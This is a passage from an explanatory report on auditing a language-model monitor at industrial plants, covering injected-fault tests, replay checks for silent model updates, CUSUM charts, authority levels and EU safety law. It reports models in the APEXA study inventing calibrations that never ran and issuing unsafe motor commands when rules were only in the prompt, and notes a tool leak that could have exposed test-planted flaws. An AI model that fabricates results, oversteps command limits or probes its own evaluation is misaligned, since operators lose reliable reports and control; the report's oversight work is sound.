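The 32 models had random names, and the researchers set the list of flaws and the scoring rules before the first run. While preparing the test, they noticed that error messages from Astra's calculation tool would have exposed the code that added the flaws. They fixed this and afterwards checked the tool calls for attempts to inspect that code. In a test of a plant monitor, a file path in the evidence record could similarly reveal that a fault was artificial if it contained the word "simulated".

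Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, or 96%. Its three runs on each model always agreed, so the 95% interval of 80% to 99% is based on 24 independent cases. It missed only the smallest reversal. An ordinary script found all 24 flaws, but the people who wrote it knew which kinds to look for. Astra also had help, because its instructions listed the three kinds of problem, though they didn't mention that anyone had planted them.

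Astra listed at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on clean models, a weakness that tests on flawed copies alone could have hidden. Across all models, 60% of the reports that a program could check failed. Most of those described a real but small irregularity, but 15% of the checkable reports described something the program did not find at all. Operators would soon ignore a monitor with a similar record on healthy machines.

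### Keeping injected faults out of normal operation

At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, the system aimed to insert a false threat in 2.9% of bags. At that rate, the hypothetical monitor would receive about 290 injected faults a month, compared with 20 real ones. If all the resulting alarms reached the control room, the crew would learn to assume that an alarm was a test.

Most injected cases should therefore run on a copy of the monitor with the same model, prompt and documents. When a test runs on the live monitor, the monitor should process the real reading immediately after the injected one. Airport screening works similarly: when a screener reports a projected item, the system immediately identifies it as a test, and the screener examines the bag again without it. Software should send the test message to the auditor and keep the injected reading out of the stored trend. Otherwise,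 next week's messages may describe a fault that never existed. The hard-wired trip must stay active and receive only the real signal.

If test messages never reach operators, the test can't show whether operators would act on them. The plant could occasionally run a drill to check this, with a supervisor who knows about the drill and can stop it.

### Waiting for the overhaul

An overhaul supplies evidence about real wear only if the crew records the wear properly. Green and Bell recommend that proof-test records state the condition "as found" as well as "as left". For a bearing, that means the crew photographs and measures it before anyone cleans or replaces it, and preferably before the inspector reads the monitor's messages.

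The auditor should decide in advance which messages to check against an inspection. If only messages from the 30 days before the inspection count, wear found in October doesn't make a "normal" message from February an error. To avoid partial verification bias, the auditor also has to separate scheduled overhauls from those that followed an alarm.

After an early repair, the auditor shouldn't count the warning as false just because no failure followed. Inspecting the old bearing can show whether it was damaged, but not how the damage would have developed. When warnings are minor and the plant's engineers judge it safe to wait, the plant could choose at random which bearings to replace now and which to leave until the next stop. That would show how often such warnings lead to worse damage. Few plants will want to do this, and it would be wrong where a failure could hurt someone.

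### Replaying a frozen set of records

A good test result applies to the instrument as it was on the day of the test. Engineers may later change the prompt or add a manual, and the company that hosts the model may update it without notice. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) includes such silent updates in its classification of AI failures. Of the 36 public incidents in the study, 53% were silent, but the collection was small and selected, so this figure isn't an estimate for industry.

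Replay is a simple way to look for these changes. The auditor stores a fixed set of evidence records, runs them through the monitor every week, and compares the new verdicts with the old ones.

| Change | Would frozen replay reveal it? |
|---|---|
| New model version or prompt | Yes, if it affects the stored cases |
| Changed manuals or procedures | Only if the replay retrieves the current documents |
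| Drifting or replaced sensor | No, because the stored readings stay the same |
| New operating conditions | No, unless the auditor adds records from them |

Verdicts on identical requests can also change. In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) sent a language model 100 requests to rank ten candidate solutions, then sent identical requests the next day. They had decided beforehand that at least 99 rankings had to match. Only 78 did, although everything the provider reported about the model stayed the same.

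In later tests, a typical pair of replays agreed on 80.5% of rankings on the same day and 80.0% on different days, so the overnight wait didn't cause the disagreement. Across four providers, typical same-day agreement ranged from 74% to 88%. When Zhu and Zhang ran an open model on their own server, agreement excluding badly formed answers was 98.7% while the server was quiet and 89.3% while it handled eight other streams of requests. Answers from shared services probably vary because the services process several users' requests together, which slightly changes the arithmetic, but the researchers could not establish this from outside.

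Their task was unusually sensitive because a ranking counted as changed if any two of ten candidates swapped places, and many candidates were almost equally good. In the first replay, the top candidate stayed the same in 95 of 100 cases. A monitor that chooses between "normal" and "fault" may be at least that stable, but an auditor has to measure its stability. Zhu and Zhang fixed their threshold without a trial run, and they estimate that a trial with about 2% of the study's calls would have shown that the threshold could not be met.

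Suppose that in trial runs of the invented monitor, 5% of verdicts change between replays when nobody has altered anything. The auditor should then expect about ten changes in a set of 200 records. If the auditor investigates whenever 17 or more verdicts change, about one replay in 42 of the unaltered monitor will cause a false alarm. The same rule would detect a new version that changes 10% of verdicts about 79% of the time. Zhu and Zhang recommend that a degraded instrument pass no more than 10% of the time. Meeting that standard here would take about 300 records, with a threshold of 23 changes.

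A change can make the instrument better or worse, so the frozen set should include known-answer cases. The auditor can then count how many verdicts went from right to wrong and how many went from wrong to right. If 12 got worse and 2 got better, chance alone would produce a split this uneven about 1% of the time.

### Adding up small changes with a CUSUM chart

A gradual decline may never look alarming in any one week. A CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up small excesses until they become noticeable. If *xₜ* is the number of missed faults in week *t*, then

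Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

The total *S* starts at zero and usually stays near zero because the allowance *k* is somewhat above the normal number of misses. The auditor investigates when *S* reaches a limit *h*.

Suppose the auditor injects 50 faults a week and the invented monitor normally misses three. With k = 4 and h = 6, a decline might look like this:

| Week | Missed faults | Calculation | Total |
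|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 + 3 − 4, raised to zero | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 + 4 − 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 + 2 − 4, raised to zero | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 + 5 − 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 6 | 1 + 6 − 4 | 3 |
| 6 | 5 | 3 + 5 − 4 | 4 |
| 7 | 7 | 4 + 7 − 4 | 7 (investigate) |

If the miss rate stays at 6%, these settings give a false alarm about once in three years. If the rate doubles to 12%, the chart takes just under four weeks on average to signal. A simpler rule, investigating after any week with eight or more misses, would take about four weeks to detect the same change but give a false alarm every two years. The chart is therefore only slightly better at detecting a doubling, though its advantage is larger for smaller, lasting changes.

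These figures assume that each week's faults are a fresh random selection from a large library. If the auditor reused the same 50, the monitor would tend to miss the same ones every week, and the calculation would no longer hold. Adding harder cases to the library would also raise the total, even if the monitor hadn't changed.

### What unlabelled data can show after a change

Suppose the plant replaces its accelerometers, and the hypothetical monitor's alarms rise from 116 to 195 a month. The increase has at least two possible explanations.

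| | The machines have more faults | The new sensors are noisier |
|---|---|---|
| Real faults | 120 | 20 |
| True alarms | 96 | 16 |
| False alarms | 99 | 179 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 49% | 8% |

The same records and messages may be compatible with both explanations, and collecting more unlabelled messages wouldn't remove the ambiguity. More generally, Garg and colleagues proved in 2022 that any method for estimating accuracy on new, unlabelled data has to assume something about how the new data differ from the old.

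The simplest estimator averages the model's stated confidence, which assumes that the model is still well calibrated after the change. For Apple's on-device model, this method would have estimated nearly 99% accuracy on general-knowledge questions that the model mostly got wrong.

Garg and colleagues' own method, average thresholded confidence, relies on a weaker assumption. If 98% of the messages in a labelled sample were right, the auditor finds the confidence level that 98% of the sample exceeded. If only 95% of next month's messages exceed that level, the estimated accuracy is 95%. The model's confidence can be too high overall, as long as the share of messages above that level still matches the share that are right. The two shares could stop matching if a new sensor makes damaged bearings look healthy, because the model might be wrong more often but just as confident as before.

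The auditor can also give more weight to old labelled cases that resemble the new ones. Suppose the monitor is wrong in 50% of start-ups and 1% of other messages. If start-ups increase from 0.5% to 5% of messages, the estimated error rate rises from about 1.2% to 3.5%. This works if a given record still indicates the same condition, which is plausible when the plant starts its compressors more often but not after a sensor has drifted. The old cases must also include some labelled start-ups.

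A fourth method assumes that only the frequency of faults has changed, and that healthy and faulty machines still produce the same kinds of records. The auditor can then use the Rogan–Gladen correction to estimate the number of faults from the number of alarms. After the sensor replacement, this method would estimate 120 faults, which matches the first explanation in the table. If the new sensors were simply noisier, that estimate would be six times too high.

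These estimates can still help the auditor decide which messages to label and when. In the accelerometer example, a crew could inspect the machines behind 20 randomly chosen alarms. They would expect to find about ten real faults if the machines had got worse, but only one or two if the sensors had become noisier.

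## What should audit results allow the instrument to do?

How much evidence a plant needs depends on how much authority it gives the model, because a wrong message does harm only through what people or machines do next. In the invented compressor monitor example, a message that misdescribes an alarm still on the screen wastes some of an engineer's time. If the crew ignores the alarm because of the message, the plant may lose a bearing.

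### Four levels of authority

| Level | What the model may do | Missing evidence that rules it out |
|---|---|---|
| Explain | Describe an alarm that fixed software has raised | A complete log, automatic checks of each message, or an estimate of how many messages are wrong |
| Advise | Suggest a diagnosis or a next step to a person who decides | Known-answer results for each kind of fault, or tests of whether the model abstains on bad data |
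| Change alarm priority | Move an alarm up or down the operator's list | Independent labels for alarms that the model would move down |
| Act | Send a command to the machine | Coded limits on commands, a separate protection system, or a safety case |

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Each level also needs the evidence for the levels before it. ADMITBench can test whether a recommendation stays within the model's authority, but the plant must first set that authority.

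Moving an alarm down the list is much riskier than moving it up, because a wrongly lowered alarm can hide a fault. A wrongly raised alarm takes some attention, though too many of them will distract operators. A plant could therefore reasonably allow a model to raise priorities long before it allows the model to lower them.

### Explaining shutdowns at two gas power plants

The energy company GE Vernova uses a language model near the bottom of this scale. *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants* (Fu and Gabriel, 2026) describes an assistant that helps engineers investigate alarms and trips (emergency shutdowns) at two gas power plants. It traces which conditions in the control software could have caused a trip, and sensor records then show which occurred. The assistant explains control logic rather than measurements, so it is not quite an instrument. It runs on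 a server inside the plant and can read plant data but cannot control anything.

The team abandoned two earlier designs that gave models more to do. In one, a vision model reconstructed the control logic from a 6,979-page PDF, but only about half of the connections it extracted were correct. The team then learned from controls engineers that the original software could export the same information directly.

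In the other design, a tool-calling agent chose which searches to run on a graph of the control logic and when to stop. Only eight kinds of search were necessary, so the team wrote fixed code for each. The model now explains the results and interprets questions that simple rules can't classify. If a question fits none of the eight searches, the assistant doesn't answer it, and if a name matches several components, it prompts the engineer to choose one.

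Fu and Gabriel compared the two approaches on 40 questions, with three runs of each.

| | Agent plans the searches | Fixed searches |
|---|---|---|
| Average correctness score from a judge model | 85% | 94% |
| Overlap between the components found in repeated runs | 61% | 100% |
| Median response time | 14.2 s | 4.8 s |
| Response time that 5% of answers exceeded | 108.6 s | 12.7 s |

The agent made between 0 and 31 database calls per question, so it sometimes answered without looking anything up. The figures for overlap and speed are convincing because they don't depend on a judge. The correctness scores are weaker evidence because all 40 questions came from eight templates and concerned the logic around one alarm, software generated the reference answers, and no independent person reviewed the grades. Fu and Gabriel treat the scores as a comparison between designs, not as an estimate of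 accuracy in the field.

Their worked example also shows why explanations need checking even when the search is right. During a trip in October 2025, a valve stayed at about 97 although its command had fallen from 100 to 40. The assistant found the relevant logic, but it described one signal as a "high-temperature condition" and several others as tank levels and pressures. The signals' names all contain the number 14, which turbine engineers conventionally use for speed signals, so the model probably guessed wrongly from the abbreviations. An experienced engineer would notice the error, but a new one might look for a temperature problem.

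Site policies prevent the plants from exporting usage data, so Fu and Gabriel do not report whether the instrument affects response times or plant availability, and people outside the plants cannot tell how often engineers accept a wrong explanation. An auditor would have to collect that information on site. Without it, the published evidence supports using the instrument only to give explanations.

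### Moving motors at a synchrotron

A model that can act needs limits that its output cannot override. *APEXA* (Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the Advanced Photon Source, a large synchrotron X-ray facility in Illinois. The system mainly analyses data, but it can also move motors on the equipment. Before each motor command, ordinary code checks the position limits, the limit switches, the size of the move, the speed and the duration.

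The team tested four language models on 50 scenarios in which the right response was to refuse, using a simulated motor controller. When the safety rules appeared only in the prompt, 15 of 200 trials produced an unsafe command, including nine very large single moves and four moves outside the permitted range. When code enforced the rules, none of the 200 trials produced an unsafe command.

This is good evidence for putting such rules in code, but Tripathi and colleagues note that the score of zero follows from the design, since the code blocks the commands that the rules forbid. The test can't establish that the rules cover every danger on a real beamline. Every scenario also called for refusal, so a controller that rejected all commands would have scored zero too. A plant should include legitimate commands in such a test and count how many the code blocks.

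A separate guard is meant to catch invented results. The service that connects APEXA to its models sometimes dropped a request to run a tool, and the models then described calibrations that had never happened, including file sizes. If a response contains a tool request but no tool ran, the guard withholds the answer and makes the model try again. Results from a tool that did run can still be misleading, because a fitting program may report success while returning nearly the same value it started with.

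The project's benchmark labels each task by the consequence of a mistake, which can be nothing, lost computing time, lost experiment time or damaged equipment. Its scoring multiplies correctness by safety, so a correct result from an unsafe action scores zero. Similar labels would help a plant decide which permissions need the most evidence.

### A decision rule for the invented monitor

Suppose the plant sets the following thresholds before the audit. The results are those of the invented monitor's expert review and injected-fault tests.

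| Permission | Threshold | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain alarms | Upper 95% limit on wrong messages is at most 4% | 3.6% | Allow |
| Recommend an extra check | Lower 95% limit on recognition is at least 80% for severe and for moderate damage | 83% for each | Allow |
| Advise waiting, or lower an alarm's priority | Upper 95% limit on missed real faults is at most 5% | Missed 3 of 10 early faults, all injected | Refuse |
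| Send commands | A safety case and coded limits | Neither exists | Refuse |

The rule treats "this can wait until the next stop" like a lower alarm priority, because both have nearly the same effect on an operator. Before the monitor could give that advice, it would need to catch about 60 confirmed real faults with no misses. At 20 faults a month, that would take at least three months, and longer if some faults stay hidden until an overhaul.

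The thresholds depend on the consequences of a wrong message. A limit of 4% allows up to 400 wrong messages a month. That may be tolerable here because code also copies the readings and the alarm flag directly to the screen, and the hard-wired trip works independently. It would be far too many if the crew saw only the model's text.

For each message, fixed software then applies these steps:

1. If the readings are old or the sensor status is not "good", show a template that reports the condition as unknown.
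2. If the model doesn't answer in time or its message fails an automatic check, show a template with the readings and the alarm flag.
3. If the message contains advice that the model has no permission to give, show the same template.
4. Otherwise show the model's message, with any active alarm beside it.

The third step works only if the model chooses its advice from a fixed list, because code can't reliably recognise reassurance in free text. A template message might read: "Bearing vibration 7.4 mm/s, limit 7.1 mm/s, sensor good. Follow the high-vibration procedure." The plant loses fairly little by falling back on template messages, judging by the engineers' ratings in the tool-wear study.

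The plant also needs conditions for withdrawing permissions.

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| The model recommends an action that the plant's procedures forbid | Show only templates |
| Someone changes the model, prompt or manuals without a retest | Show only templates |
| At least 23 of 300 verdicts change in the weekly replay | Show only templates |
| The CUSUM total for missed faults reaches 6 | Withdraw advice but keep explanations |
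| The upper limit on wrong messages rises above 4% | Show only templates |

Even when nothing is wrong with the monitor, the replay rule will withdraw it about three times in two years. These false withdrawals, and the rarer ones from the CUSUM rule, are acceptable because the crew still receives every alarm.

Before the model returns to service, engineers should find and fix the cause of the failure, then test the model on known-answer cases they haven't seen. The model should then run for a month with its messages going only to the auditor. If it passes, it can explain alarms again, and after another good month it can give advice.

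The auditor should record every attempt to return a model to service. If a degraded model has a 10% chance of passing a single attempt, it has a 27% chance of passing at least one of three independent attempts. A failed attempt should therefore lead to a new fix, not another run of the same test.

### What standards and laws require

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic systems that protect people and property, and IEC 61511 applies its approach to process plants such as refineries. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) repeats IEC 61508's definition of a safety function as one meant to achieve or maintain a safe state "in respect of a specific hazardous event".

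The compressor's hard-wired trip performs a safety function, but the hypothetical monitor doesn't, as long as the plant's hazard analysis doesn't rely on it to prevent accidents. If engineers accept a less reliable trip because they expect the monitor to warn the crew first, the monitor becomes part of the protection. The whole chain from sensor to operator would then need a reliability target and proof tests.

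Those targets are hard to meet. For functions that rarely have to operate, the first three integrity levels of IEC 61508 allow average failure probabilities of up to 10%, 1% and 0.1%. By the rule of three, supporting these limits would take about 30, 300 and 3,000 independent tests without a failure. The standard also requires measures against systematic failures, which follow from a particular cause such as a design mistake, so test results alone aren't enough. A model that misreads the same kind of record every time is failing systematically.

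The ISO/IEC document is a technical report, so it offers information rather than requirements. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional protection around equipment that AI controls, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. A three-part successor, TS 22440, is in development. *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1* will set requirements. Part 3 gives examples, and the comment period for its draft closed in April 2026.

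Under European law, the rules for an AI system depend mainly on whether it is a safety component. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, defines this as a component that fulfils a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. The definition excludes systems used only for non-safety purposes such as convenience or performance, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. A vendor therefore can't avoid the rules simply by calling a product an assistant.

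| Rules | When they cover an instrument | Date |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 and, in process plants, IEC 61511 | The plant relies on it to prevent a hazardous event | Already in use |
| AI Act, Annex III | It is a safety component in critical infrastructure, such as the supply of gas or electricity | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Annex I, Section A | It is a safety component of a listed product, such as pressure equipment, that needs third-party assessment | 2 August 2028 |
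| Machinery Regulation | It is part of a machine, or a safety component for one | 20 January 2027, with added AI requirements by 2 August 2028 |

Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime, under a written plan included in the technical documentation. The duty has little practical effect until the high-risk rules apply, on the two AI Act dates in the table. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the plan.

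The amendment removes most of the AI Act's direct obligations for AI in machines. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, including ones that reflect Article 72 of the AI Act.

The invented monitor would probably fall outside the AI Act's high-risk rules, since the trip protects the compressor without it. That could change if the plant cancelled its manual inspections and relied on the monitor instead. The Act covers high-risk systems that were on the market before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Replacing the language model might be such a change, so a plant should settle whether it counts with its supplier before an update.

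### Should a language model ever be part of a safety function?

Nine cybersecurity agencies from seven countries, including the American agency CISA, advise that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in computer systems that monitor or control physical equipment. Their voluntary guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), gives as its main reasons that the models may be unreliable and can invent plausible but false information. It also recommends thresholds at which a plant returns to a system without AI.

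Nobody can specify how a language model should respond to every possible record, and a supplier's update can make old test results irrelevant. A vibration switch does the compressor's most important safety job and has far fewer ways to fail than a language model.

The case for bounded use is that a safety argument concerns the whole system, including the protection around the model. ISO/IEC aims to help developers use AI appropriately within safety functions, and the methods it covers include supervision that keeps a system within safe limits. APEXA's motor checks work similarly. A complete ban could also mean missing a hazard that a model might detect in maintenance notes but no fixed rule would catch.

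These positions are closer than they appear. If code blocks every dangerous command, the safety case rests mostly on the code, and a critic of language models could accept the arrangement. The problem is harder when code can't recognise a dangerous decision. For example, no simple limit can establish that an alarm is safe to ignore, because that depends on whether the bearing is healthy. The safety case would then need strong evidence about the model itself, which the invented monitor doesn't have. So the model should stay outside the safety function here, although it could add warnings to the plant's existing ones.

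### When advice steers the operator

A model can still influence decisions when a person is in charge. CISA warns that operators who rely too much on AI may miss critical information when the AI misses it, and may lose the skills they need to run equipment without AI. Its guidance gives no measurements of how often this happens. CISA suggests training staff to check outputs against other sources, such as separate sensors or their own senses.

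Suppose the example monitor misses four faults each month, and operators on their rounds would normally catch two of them. If the operators come to trust the monitor's messages and catch only one, three faults stay hidden, although the model's accuracy hasn't changed. The monitor may still be worth having, but an audit of its messages alone would overestimate its benefit.

Wording can reduce the risk. "No vibration limit exceeded" is safer than "the bearing is healthy" because it reports what the instrument measured without ruling out faults the instrument may have missed. Operators could also record their own assessment of an alarm before reading the model's explanation, at least when the alarm isn't urgent. Counting how often they disagree with the model would be useful, but a low count could mean either that the model's advice is good or that nobody questions it.

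To measure directly how the model's explanations affect crews, the plant could randomly show either the explanation or a template when a non-urgent alarm occurs, keeping the alarm and the required procedure the same. The auditor could then compare how often crews inspect the machine, how long they take and what they find. If crews who read the model's text inspect less often and miss more faults, the plant should withdraw the text even if nearly every sentence in it is correct.
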